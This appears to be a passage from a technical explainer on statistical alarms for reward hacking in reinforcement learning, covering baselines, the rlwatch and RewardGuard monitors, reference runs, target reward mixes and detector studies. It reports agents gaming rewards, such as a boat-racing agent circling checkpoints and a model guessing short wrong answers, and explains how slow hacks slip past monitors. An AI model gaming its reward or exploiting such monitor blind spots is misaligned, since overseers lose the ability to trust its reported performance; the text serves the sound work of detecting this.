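A rolling baseline compares each new value with the n values before it. If a reward rises by the same amount b at every check, without noise, the new value is b(n + 1)/2 above the mean of the previous n. The standard deviation of those n values is b√(n(n + 1)/12). Dividing one by the other gives:

z = √(3(n + 1) / n)

The slope b cancels out, so a steep rise has the same z-score as a gentle one. The z-score is 1.76 for a window of 30 values and only 2.12 for a window of two, so it never reaches a threshold of 3.

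Noise makes the trend even harder to see. If the reward rises at each check by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, it climbs by three of those standard deviations every 30 checks, but the average z-score is only about 1.2.

If the log is compared with its own recent windows, the alarm doesn't go off when reward rises through ordinary learning, and it can still catch a sudden jump. But a hack that spreads over several windows will look just like learning.

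### Frozen baselines flag progress

If engineers freeze the baseline after the first 30 values of the same noise-free trend, the z-score passes 3 at the twelfth check after that and keeps growing, again regardless of the slope. A frozen baseline will therefore raise an alarm in practically any run where the agent keeps improving.

It also preserves any fault that was present when it was set. Suppose the delivery robot's task share is 70% when healthy and 80% when it neglects safety, with a standard deviation of 2 points in either state. The table shows what happens if the fault affects none, half or all of the baseline's 20 windows.

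| Baseline windows with the fault | Baseline mean | Baseline standard deviation | z-score with the fault (80%) | z-score after repair (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2 points | +5 | 0 |
| Half | 75% | 5.5 points | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| All | 80% | 2 points | 0 | −5 |

In the last row, the alarm doesn't fire during the fault, but it does fire when someone fixes it. In the middle row, it never fires. Waiting longer before freezing the baseline skips the agent's poor early performance, but it also makes it more likely that a fault appears before the freeze.

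### How one monitor handles this

rlwatch is an open-source Python library that monitors language models during training with PPO or GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms. (GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.) Its reward rules mostly use frozen or fixed limits, so healthy learning can set them off.

The main rule in rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* compares the current variance with a frozen baseline. The software skips the first 50 training steps and calculates the baseline from the next 20. It sends a warning when the variance exceeds 3 times the baseline and a critical alert at 6 times. The rule is meant to catch a hack while it is spreading and the variance is high, as it was with the word "silver".

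Ordinary learning can also raise the variance of a 0/1 reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it rises from 0.0475 to 0.1875 as the success rate rises from 5% to 25%. The new variance is 3.9 times the baseline, so the model's progress triggers a warning.

| Success rate during the baseline | Success rate that triggers a warning | Success rate that triggers a critical alert |
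|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 6.3% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | never |
| 10% | never | never |

This variance can't exceed 0.25, so an exploit that already earns the reward in 10% of answers during the baseline can spread to every answer without tripling the variance.

Small batches cause further false alarms. With eight answers per step and a steady 5% success rate, about 6% of steps contain two or more correct answers, which is enough to push a step's variance above three times the average. According to rlwatch, sparse 0/1 rewards may need a higher multiplier. But the true variance can rise to at most 5.3 times its value at a 5% success rate, so with a multiplier of 6, only noise could trigger the rule.

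A second rule checks for two clusters of rewards, one normal and one from a hack. It uses the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985). The dip is the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and that of the closest distribution with a single peak. rlwatch applies the test to a buffer of up to 200 rewards and sends a warning if the p-value is below 0.05.

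Rewards of 0 or 1 naturally form two clusters. The dip of such a sample is half the fraction of the rarer value. Mächler notes in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that a sample of half zeros and half ones has the largest possible dip, 0.25. A formula in MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015) gives a 5% critical value of about 0.037 for 200 rewards, though it was fitted to samples of 500 or more. The warning should therefore come once about 15 of the 200 answers are correct.

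Many models pass that point before training starts. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), for example, a model predicting people's opinions answered 21.4% of validation questions correctly before any reinforcement learning. A 0/1 reward at that success rate has a dip of 0.107, nearly three times the critical value. By default, rlwatch uses a simplified dip test that may miss borderline cases, but 0/1 rewards are not borderline. The variance check is the primary signal, according to rlwatch's *FAQ*.

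### Fifty steps in one direction

A third rule, in rlwatch's *Reward mean drift*, is meant to catch slow hacks that don't change the variance. It sends a warning when the mean reward has moved in the same direction for 50 steps in a row and by more than 0.1 in total.

Noise makes such a streak very unlikely unless the trend is steep. If the noise at each step is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the change from one step to the next has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With an upward trend of 3σ per step, each step has a 1.7% chance of moving down, and the chance of 50 upward moves in a row is about 42%. That chance falls below 2% with a trend of 2σ, and below one in a million with a trend of 1σ.

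A trend of 3σ per step is very steep. When a model answers 64 questions per step and gets 25% right, σ for the success rate is about 5.4 percentage points. Fifty steps at 3σ per step would raise the success rate by more than 800 points, which is impossible. With a 0/1 reward, the rule would have a reasonable chance of firing only if each step had several thousand answers. It will therefore miss most slow drift, whether from hacking or learning.

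With smoothing, the rule would fire often, but mostly on healthy runs. If engineers log the average of the last 100 steps, a trend of only 0.03σ per step has the same 42% chance of producing 50 upward moves.

rlwatch says plainly that the rule can't distinguish reward hacking from legitimate learning, which is why it sends only warnings. Its advice is to read the model's answers. If they look good, rlwatch's *Playbook* suggests a longer warm-up or a longer streak to prevent more false alarms. Either change makes a later hack harder to catch.

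Users can choose between a rolling and a frozen baseline for some other metrics, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually its initial version. rlwatch's *Detectors* warns that a rolling baseline "silently follows slow drift", but rlwatch keeps it as the default for KL divergence so that existing setups work as before. The baseline for reward variance is always frozen.

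There is little evidence that the alarms stay silent on healthy runs. The rlwatch tutorial *TRL + GRPO end-to-end (CPU, ~5 minutes)* trains a small model to begin its answers with "YES", first with a learning rate that is far too high and then with a safe one. It calls the lack of alerts in the second run a "no-false-positive guarantee". But even if half of all healthy runs raised an alarm, a single run would still have a 50% chance of raising none. The tutorial also doesn't report whether the model learned anything in the safe run, so the rewards may hardly have changed.

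### Predicting the learning curve

Another option is to predict how the reward should rise and look for departures from the prediction. In *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found the same three phases in each: a slow start, rapid improvement and a plateau. They could predict when the plateau would begin from the model's size, its initial performance and how far training had progressed.

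*Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a curve with these phases from a simplified model of training. In its critically damped case, the expected reward at step t is:

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

R₀ is the initial reward, R∞ is the plateau and ω sets how fast the reward rises. The curve starts flat and is steepest at step 1/ω, when the model has made 26% of its total gain.

It is hard to tell from the early part of such a curve where it will end. Suppose one run will gain 40 percentage points in total, with ω = 0.02, and another will gain 80, with ω = 0.0141. By step 50 they have gained 10.6 and 12.7 points, a difference that noise could easily hide. A forecast from the first 50 steps must therefore allow for a wide range of later rewards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) generally leaves out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when it fits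 a similar S-shaped curve to the pass rate. That pass rate is measured on held-out prompts, whereas the log records training rewards.

A good fit doesn't prove that the run is healthy either. A successful exploit can go through the same three phases if it is rare at first, spreads quickly as training reinforces it and then levels off. If engineers keep refitting the curve as the run continues, the hack will become part of the expected curve, much as it becomes part of a rolling baseline.

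### Using whole runs as the reference

Engineers can avoid choosing a formula by running the same training recipe several times with different random seeds. They then compare each step of a new run with the same step of the earlier, healthy runs.

For example, they could use five runs to calculate the mean reward and standard deviation at each step, smoothing the standard deviation over neighbouring steps because five values give only a rough estimate. They could then train 19 more runs and record the largest absolute z-score each one reaches at any step. The highest of these becomes the alarm level, and a new run triggers an alarm as soon as its absolute z-score exceeds that level.

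A new healthy run will deviate more than all 19 earlier healthy runs 5% of the time, provided the runs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change any of the probabilities. Each of the 20 runs is then equally likely to have the largest deviation. Myllymäki, Mrkvička and colleagues (2013) prove the general result in *Global envelope tests for spatial processes*. With nine earlier runs instead of 19, the false-alarm rate would be 10%, and with four it would be 20%.

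The 5% false-alarm rate applies to the whole run, however many times the engineers check it. It holds even if rewards are correlated, skewed or increasingly noisy, because each run counts as a single observation. A poor estimate of the mean curve doesn't change the rate either, but it makes real faults harder to detect.

The 19 runs must be separate from the five used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. Otherwise their z-scores would be too small, as happens when a window includes the value under test. The alarm level would then be too low for new runs, and the false alarm rate would exceed 5%.

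It would also be a mistake to draw a band between the lowest and highest reference values at each step and raise an alarm whenever a new run leaves it. In an example from Myllymäki and colleagues with 99 simulated curves, a healthy curve had a 2% chance of falling outside the band at any single point, but about a 36% chance of leaving it somewhere. The software package in *GET* (2019) instead draws bands that control the error rate for the whole curve.

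Some of these methods need more curves than it is practical to train. *Benchmarking multi-component signal processing methods in the time-frequency plane* (2024) recommends 2,499 simulations for a version that ranks the curves at every point. The largest-deviation rule can work with 19. Resampling whole runs, as BFAR resamples episodes, wouldn't much reduce the number of curves that have to be trained, because it can't produce a deviation larger than those already seen.

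### What the reference runs cost

The example requires 24 healthy runs before a team can monitor a new one, so it makes sense only for small models or for recipes that the team will use many times. Large training experiments already take a lot of compute, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the study behind the S-shaped pass-rate curve used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

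Even 19 runs give only a rough guarantee. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have collected, and about one set in seven has a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

Fewer runs might be enough if healthy runs hardly differed, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the opinion-prediction study, three runs with different seeds gained 1.8, 6.4 and 3.9 percentage points, or about 5, 18 and 11 of the 283 validation questions. By contrast, three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) ended with average scores of 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 on six mathematics benchmarks. These are final scores, so the runs could still have differed during training.

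Noise within one run is a poor substitute for this comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. If the true variance is twice what the limits assume, a threshold of 3 standard deviations is effectively 2.1, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.27% to 3.4% per check.

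Healthy runs also differ in when they start to improve. If the success rate normally rises by one percentage point per step during the rapid phase, a healthy run that starts improving ten steps late will be about 10 points below the others. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation at each step allows for this, but a fault then has to be larger to stand out during rapid learning.

### When the recipe changes

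Reference runs are valid only for the recipe that produced them. A larger model may learn much faster. According to the survey, one large model matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A healthy run of the larger model could therefore rise above the smaller model's band early on. Harder training questions could push a healthy run below the band.

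Changing the reward is especially awkward because engineers often do it in response to a hack. They can rescore saved answers from old runs with the new reward program, but the models that produced those answers had learned to satisfy the old one. A model trained on the new reward will behave differently, so the engineers need new reference runs.

The reference runs must also be healthy. If a recipe usually leads to hacking, most of the 24 runs will contain the hack and the alarm will treat it as normal, as happens with a contaminated warm-up. Someone has to read sample answers from each run before using that run as a reference.

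Engineers can save a copy of the policy, record its rewards, and compare them with the rewards from running the same copy later. This comparison remains valid while the agent learns because the saved policy is fixed, as Greenberg and Mannor's test requires. It can reveal a broken sensor or an accidental change to the scoring, but not a hack that the agent learned after the engineers saved the copy.

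## Why can a fixed target mix mislead when the correct mix is unknown?

Designers can declare a target mix before training starts, which avoids the need for reference runs and the risk of a contaminated baseline. But a target such as 70% task reward and 30% safety reward is useful only if a healthy agent would produce it, and designers rarely know whether it would. They choose how much reward the program gives for each behavior, but the share of reward that comes from each behavior also depends on the agent's skill and environment.

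### Weights and shares

Suppose the delivery robot's reward is 0.7 times a delivery score plus 0.3 times a safety score, and both scores run from 0 to 1. The robot's safety score is steady at 0.9 from the start, while its delivery score gradually rises as it learns.

| Delivery score | Task reward | Safety reward | Task share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 56% |
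| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 70% |

The weights are the same in every row, but the task share rises from 21% to 70%. With a target task share of 70% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm would fire until the delivery score reached about 0.72. If the trained robot then moved to a crowded district and its safety score fell to 0.5, the task share would rise to 81% even if its deliveries did not change.

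A component can also make up a large share of the reward without affecting what the agent learns. Suppose every route earns 3 safety points, while task points vary from 4 to 10 and average 7. Safety supplies 30% of the reward on average but gives the robot no reason to prefer one route to another. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so the constant 3 points would cancel out. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, describes how components whose values vary a lot can dominate GRPO's training signal even when other components have substantial weights.

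*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure of a reward component's effect, called influence. The agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each component. A component's influence is how much leaving out its estimate changes the direction in which training pushes the agent's actions. A component that gives about the same reward whatever the agent does has little influence, even if its estimated future reward is large.

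The correct mix of influence among reward components isn't fixed either. On a simulated obstacle course for a two-legged walker, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, and the reward for moving forward overtook it as the walker improved.

Changing the reward weights doesn't reliably produce the desired mix. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) notes that doubling the reward for a power system's output doesn't necessarily double the output. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a language model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights.

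In an extreme example from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers under 200 tokens (pieces of words). When they simply added the two rewards, the model learned to skip the working and guess. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, it gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens, while a model trained only on correctness solved the problem in 205. Both rewards were legitimate, and their sum kept rising as correctness collapsed. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

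A simplified version of their theoretical model suggests why. Suppose no answer can be both short and correct, and the weights are 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for brevity. A short guess always earns 0.3. If the model solves 30% of the problems it works through, a full attempt earns only 0.21 on average, so training favours guessing. If it solves 60%, a full attempt earns 0.42 on average, so training favours solving. The logged reward ends up coming entirely from brevity in the first case and entirely from correctness in the second, although the weights are 70/30 in both.

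### A better robot can fail the test

Over ten healthy episodes, the robot earns 70 task points and 30 safety points. The table compares it with three other robots, again with a 70/30 target and a 5-point tolerance.

| Robot | Task points | Safety points | Task share | Tolerance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 30 | 70% | no alarm |
| Better at deliveries | 120 | 30 | 80% | alarm |
| Half as good at both | 35 | 15 | 70% | no alarm |
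| Exploiting a loophole | 140 | 60 | 70% | no alarm |

The last robot repeatedly delivers the same parcel to the same doorstep in an empty car park. It earns task points for each delivery and safety points for keeping clear of people, although nobody is there. Its mix of task and safety points matches the target exactly, even though it does nothing useful.

The check raises an alarm only for the robot that improved. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several goals, one policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If points measure what the designers care about, the second robot dominates the first, and the first dominates the third. Any designer who wants more deliveries and more safety would rank the robots in that order without deciding how much a delivery is worth compared with safety, but the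 check against the target mix doesn't take this ranking into account.

If the safety points stay at 30, the task points must stay between about 56 and 90 to avoid an alarm. The robot can therefore improve its deliveries by only 29% before triggering one, unless it also earns more safety points, which may be impossible if it already keeps clear of everyone.

An alarm for low total reward would catch the third robot. It would miss the fourth, which has the highest total of all.

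### Penalties

In the examples so far, the safety component only adds to the reward. Suppose instead that it never adds points and subtracts them when the robot comes too close to people, and that the robot earns 10 task points per episode.

| Safety penalty | Total reward | Task share | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| −2 | 8 | 125% | −25% |
| −8 | 2 | 500% | −400% |
| −10 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
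| −11 | −1 | −1,000% | 1,100% |

The perfectly safe robot in the first row is 30 points away from a 70/30 target. The shares become very large in magnitude as the total approaches zero and change sign when it crosses zero, so the most dangerous robot in the table has by far the largest safety share.

Ignoring the minus signs keeps the shares between 0% and 100%, but then the target makes no sense. A robot that earns 10 task points per episode would have to lose about 4.3 points for dangerous driving each time to reach 70/30.

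Designers could add a fixed bonus to the safety component so that it is usually positive. With a penalty of 2, a bonus of 5 points per episode gives a mix of 77/23, and a bonus of 10 gives 56/44. The robot has no reason to behave differently, because it gets the bonus whatever it does. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the zero point of a reward scale is typically arbitrary. Each component's share depends on where that zero is set, so two teams with equivalent rewards and identical robots can log different mixes.

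### A change in the tasks

The overall mix can also change because the robot gets different work. Suppose it makes deliveries in a quiet suburb, where 90% of its reward comes from the task, and in a crowded town centre, where the task supplies 50%. Both kinds of delivery pay the same total reward on average. If the sampler, the software that chooses the next task, picks each kind half the time, the task share is:

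0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

If someone changes the sampler so that 30% of deliveries are in the suburb and 70% are in the town centre, it becomes:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%

This is 8 points below the target, so the alarm fires even though the robot drives exactly as before in both places. When the two kinds of task give different amounts of reward, the mix can be off target even with equal sampling. For example, if suburban deliveries gave twice as much total reward, the task share would be 77%.

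Pooling can also hide changes. If the suburb and the town centre are sampled equally and give the same average reward, the task share could fall from 90% to 80% in the suburb and rise from 50% to 60% in the town centre, and the overall mix would still be 70/30.

Giving each kind of task its own baseline solves both problems, but each baseline then has less data. Suppose each step gives a reward of exactly 1 and a 200-step window contains 100 independent steps from each place. The standard deviation of the task share is 3 percentage points in the suburb and 5 in the town centre. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points in each place, about 38% of healthy windows would raise at least one false alarm. The engineers would need longer windows, or separate thresholds based on the noise in each place.

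### Testing against a range

Designers who don't know the correct mix can declare a range instead of a single figure. Suppose they think the task share should be about 70%, but a healthy robot of this design settles at 75%. The share varies from window to window with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a fault would raise it to 82%.

| Accepted range | False alarms on the healthy robot | Chance of catching the fault in one window |
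|---|---|---|
| 65% to 75% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 62.5% to 77.5% | 11% | 99% |
| 60% to 80% | 0.6% | 84% |
| 55% to 85% | practically none | 7% |

A range of 60% to 80% works well here only because the fault moves the share outside it. Another fault that lowered the share from 75% to 65% would be a bigger change, but the alarm would have only a 0.6% chance of detecting it in any one window.

Collecting data over longer windows makes the measurement of the robot's share more precise, but it doesn't reduce the designers' doubt about what the share should be. Suppose they express that doubt as a standard deviation of 5 points around 70%. Combined with the 2 points of noise, this gives a standard deviation of √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4 points, so a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations raises an alarm only when the share is at least 13.5 points from 70%. Removing the noise would reduce this only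 to 12.5 points. If the designers knew the correct mix exactly, the same threshold would detect a deviation of 5 points, even with the noise.

The width of the range should reflect how much the designers really know, and inverse reward design is one way to think about this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that

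P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value)

where the true value is how good the resulting behaviour is, in the environment the designer had in mind and by the designer's real standards. A larger β means a more competent designer. Weights that lead to the same behaviour in that environment have the same true value, so the designer's choice among them reveals nothing about what the designer wants.

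Suppose the robot's designers had in mind a street with a fast route worth 10 for delivery and 4 for safety, and a slow route worth 8 and 5. The fast route is better for any task weight above one third. Weights of 0.5 and 0.7 therefore give the same result, so if the designers write 0.7, that is only weak evidence of which route they would prefer elsewhere.

On a narrower street, the fast route earns 10 for the task and 1 on the other term, and the slow route earns 8 and 4. A task weight of 0.7 now favours the fast route, while 0.5 favours the slow one. With the written weights, the log would show a task share of 96% on the fast route and 82% on the slow one. Either could be the correct mix, depending on a preference that the designers never had to express. Until they express it, the expected range for this street has to include both figures.

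Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea on simulated robots in a small grid world. The designer had forgotten that the world might contain lava, so the written reward didn't penalize it. Robots that allowed for uncertainty about the reward and planned for the worst plausible case entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The experiments did not involve alarms. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of known features, and each inference requires solving a planning problem, which is hard in complex environments. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

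*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing from actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend training several policies when weights are hard to choose, and letting the people affected pick one. They also object to engineers making the choice alone. For example, a local council or government should decide how a reservoir's operators balance irrigation against the risk of flooding.

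The robot's designers could train three robots with different reward weights and show the city how many parcels each delivers per hour and how often it comes too close to someone. The reward mix of the robot the city chooses would be a target supported by evidence, but it would be valid only for that robot's skill level and the streets in the trial.

### Limits in real units

A target share of reward is an indirect way to specify that a robot should be safe. Designers can instead directly limit what they care about, such as near misses per hour, and require a minimum number of deliveries. The better robot in the earlier table then passes if it has no more near misses than before, and the robot that is half as good at both fails on deliveries. The delivery count should come from a source the robot can't manipulate, such as customers' receipts. Otherwise, the robot in the car park may also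 pass.

Constrained reinforcement learning builds such limits into training. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time and avoiding lava 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. Only two of the 49 combinations produced a character that met both requirements and did well at the main task. When they added a third requirement, to have energy left 99% of the time, none of the 343 combinations worked.

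They then let the training software set the weights. After each batch, it updates the weight of every requirement:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (violation rate − allowed rate))

The weight rises while the character breaks a limit and falls once the character complies, so training can return to the main task. The character can collect any mix of rewards as long as it stays within the limits.

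Real units also make a limit easier to choose. "No more than 1% of the time in lava" has an obvious meaning, whereas a limit on an abstract cost may not. Roy and colleagues mention a team that first had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range of costs to expect.

This approach can also fail. When the researchers set an impossible requirement, that the character never touch the ground, the weight on that requirement kept growing until learning collapsed. They fixed this by limiting the weights to fractions that sum to one. When they set five achievable requirements at once, the character learned to satisfy all of them but didn't reach its goal. It did both after the researchers also required it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

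The main difficulty for an alarm is that serious events are rare. Suppose the designers allow one collision per 100 hours of driving. They would then expect 10 collisions in 1,000 hours, and an alarm that triggers at 16 or more would have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If the true rate doubled, this alarm would detect the change 84% of the time, but only after 1,000 hours. Near misses are more frequent and would give an earlier warning, provided their rate rises and falls with the collision rate.

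### What a declared target is good for

Despite these problems, a declared target is still useful because it records what the designers intended before they saw any results. Colleagues can question the figure before training begins, and nobody can quietly redefine the robot's behaviour as normal afterwards.

A bad warm-up also doesn't affect a declared target. If the robot neglects safety from the first episode and its task share is 80% throughout, there will still be a gap of 10 points from the target. RewardGuard's free tier can therefore raise an alarm when a z-score based on a contaminated warm-up would not.

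A rough target is enough to catch gross mistakes. If a programmer enters a distance in centimetres where the reward program uses metres, the safety component might give 300 points per episode instead of 3. The task share would fall from 70% to about 2%, far outside any sensible range. A component that always gives zero reward because of a programming error would be equally obvious.

RewardGuard makes the stronger claim that one component starting to dominate the others signals "potential drift or hacking". It is reasonable to check the agent's behaviour when this happens, but the target mix doesn't prove what the correct behaviour is, and anyone who automatically reweights the components to match it is assuming that it does.

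### Automatic reweighting

The quickest way to bring a share back to its target is to change the weights. RewardGuard's free tier only recommends new weights, but its paid tier calculates and adjusts them by default. The sample report for the free tier has shares of 75.2% and 24.8% for components A and B, with a target of 60/40. The multipliers that restore the target are:

A: 60 / 75.2 = 0.80

B: 40 / 24.8 = 1.61

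If someone applies these multipliers to the same episodes, the logged mix becomes 60/40 and the alarm stops. The agent's actions have not changed, so if it was exploiting a loophole before, it still is.

The report's recommended multipliers, 0.82 and 1.54, give a 62/38 mix, which is within the 5-point tolerance. But its summary lists a decrease of about 15.2% in one weight and an equal increase in the other. That figure is a difference in percentage points of share, misstated as a percentage change in weight. Following the summary would give 69/31, still 9 points off target.

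The new weights change what the agent learns next. With the exact multipliers, a point from B is worth twice as much as before relative to a point from A, so the agent now benefits from giving up a point of A if it gains more than half a point of B, rather than more than one. That could be a useful correction if the agent was neglecting B, but it could do harm if A's share was high for a good reason.

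The robot earned 120 task points and 30 safety points, so the software would multiply task points by 0.875 and safety points by 1.5. This would return the log to 70/30 and make each safety point worth 71% more relative to a task point. If the robot became even better at deliveries, the software would lower their relative value again. At some point the robot might earn more reward by making fewer deliveries in exchange for a small gain in safety that nobody had asked for.

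The monitor in RewardGuard's paid tier adjusts its multipliers when it flags a component. The new multipliers affect training only when a program passes them to the environment, as the package's example code does whenever the status is "critical".

The software could correct towards either the warm-up baseline or the declared target, and the two can conflict. Suppose a component's baseline share is 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and its target is 70%. If the share rises to 66%, the monitor flags it because its z-score is 3. Moving the share towards the 70% target then raises the z-score towards 5, while moving it back to 60% takes it further from the target.

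By default, the software applies 20% of the required correction at each step, but it measures the share over a rolling window of 200 steps, so the measured share lags behind changes to the weights. Suppose the share is 10 points off and the software recalculates the correction at every step. After five steps, the new weights contain nearly the whole 10-point correction, but the rolling share has moved by only about 0.15 points because almost all of the window still reflects the old weights. The software would therefore keep correcting and overshoot badly.

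Some targets are also impossible to reach by reweighting. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains that a fixed weighted sum can't find certain compromises, even when no other policy is better on every objective. Suppose the robot can drive fast for 10 task points and 1 safety point, drive cautiously for 1 and 10, or take a middle course for 5 and 5. With equal weights, each extreme is worth 5.5 and the middle course is worth 5. With any other weights, one of the extremes is worth more than 5.5. Software with a 50/50 target would therefore push the robot from one extreme to the other. If the robot spent equal time at each, the raw points in a long enough window would be split 50/50, even though it never took the middle course.

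Changing weights during training can be useful. The same paper does it deliberately, to reach compromises that fixed weights miss. *APEX* (2026), which trains image generators, adapts the weights because some objectives stop improving earlier than others and benefit less from further emphasis. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the penalty for falling was discouraging their walker from trying to walk, so they started its weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. The walker made more progress early on and finished training with the weights that the designers had originally chosen. PyTorch's debugging guide suggests letting the weights of auxiliary rewards decay over time. Both schedules change the log's mix as planned, so a fixed target would raise an alarm about a change that the engineers made themselves.

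Changing the weights can also disrupt learning, because an agent's estimates of future reward depend on the weights used when it learned them. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes a network whose estimates depend explicitly on the current weights, so it can adapt when they change. An ordinary agent connected to an automatic reweighting tool lacks this mechanism.

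A person can make the same correction more carefully between runs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that searches for better programs by maximizing a score. If it improves one part of the score and ignores the rest, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises lowering that part's weight, and warns that finding suitable weights may take two or three trial runs. Developers can examine the programs from each trial before deciding whether the new weights are better.

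When an agent pursues an easy reward at the expense of an important one, changing how the rewards combine may work better than changing their weights. Liu and colleagues describe giving the easy reward only when the agent has reached a set standard on the hard one. In their experiments, this improved the high-priority objective more than increasing its weight did. Li and colleagues used a similar rule, rewarding short answers only when they were correct. With four attempts per problem, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 58% of problems, compared with 22% when they added the rewards together. Its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

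The robot's designers could likewise award safety points only for episodes where a customer confirms a delivery, so that circling an empty car park would earn none. If they also reweight the rewards, they should log the original points and the weights separately and run the alarm on the original points, because a change in the weights could otherwise hide a change in the robot's behaviour.

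## How well do statistical alarms find reward hacking?

Alarms that use only rewards seem to catch some reward hacking, and detectors that also use an independent measure of quality seem to catch more. The evidence for both claims is weak because few researchers have tested such alarms, the most relevant study reports contradictory figures, and none of the studies below tests the shares of reward components against a target mix.

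These studies usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that come from hacked episodes. Recall is the share of hacked episodes that trigger an alarm, which is equivalent to a test's power. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

### Rewards alone, or the true objective too

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) trained agents in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid mazes. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, of which 21.3% were hacked. The researchers built six detectors, each for a different kind of hacking, and combined them in a weighted vote.

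Two of the detectors use only rewards. The reward tampering detector condenses each episode into ten statistics, such as the mean, the variance and the number of jumps larger than three standard deviations, and flags unusual combinations. The exploitation detector looks for extreme scores. It sets bounds at the median plus or minus three median absolute deviations (MADs), but flags scores that fall outside the middle half of the data by more than three times the width of that half (the interquartile range). If healthy scores follow a normal distribution, about 4% of them fall outside the MAD bounds, compared with about one in 400,000 outside the interquartile limits.

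Two other detectors need a measure of the true objective, such as whether the agent completed the game. The specification-gaming detector compares the ratio of reward to true performance with the same ratio in normal episodes. The proxy-optimization detector raises an alarm when the correlation between reward and true performance drops by more than 0.5.

| Detector | Information used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
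|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | rewards | 72.1% | 74.8% | 0.734 |
| Exploitation | rewards | 75.1% | 79.8% | 0.774 |
| Proxy optimization | rewards and true objective | 78.9% | 83.4% | 0.811 |
| Specification gaming | rewards and true objective | 82.3% | 87.1% | 0.846 |
| Objective misalignment | actions | 77.6% | 81.2% | 0.794 |
| Wireheading | checks on the reward software | 81.2% | 84.7% | 0.829 |
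| All six | all of the above | 78.4% | 81.7% | 0.800 |

The detectors that use the true objective score higher than those that use only rewards, but they target different kinds of hacking. A fairer comparison is between the full system and a one-class support vector machine, a standard outlier detector that used the same ten reward statistics and was tested on every kind of hacking. The outlier detector had 68.7% precision and 62.3% recall. With 21.3% of episodes hacked, these figures imply that it flagged about 7.7% of healthy episodes, compared with 6.1% for the full system. The full system also caught about 19 more of every 100 hacked episodes.

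Much of that gain seems to come from using the true objective. Removing either detector that used it lowered the full system's F1 from 0.800 to about 0.76, while removing either reward-only detector lowered it to about 0.79.

The study's simplest baseline, a fixed threshold on a ratio, had a precision of 42.3% and a recall of 65.1%. Flagging every episode would have had a precision of 21.3%. This baseline is the study's closest method to a tolerance rule, although the ratio is presumably of reward to true performance, not one component's share.

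A well-known boat-racing agent shows why the true objective helps so much. It learned to drive in circles, collecting the same checkpoints repeatedly instead of finishing the race. On recreated episodes, the specification-gaming detector flagged this by comparing the checkpoints collected with progress in the race. That comparison is impossible if the log contains only checkpoint rewards, and a high score could equally come from an excellent driver.

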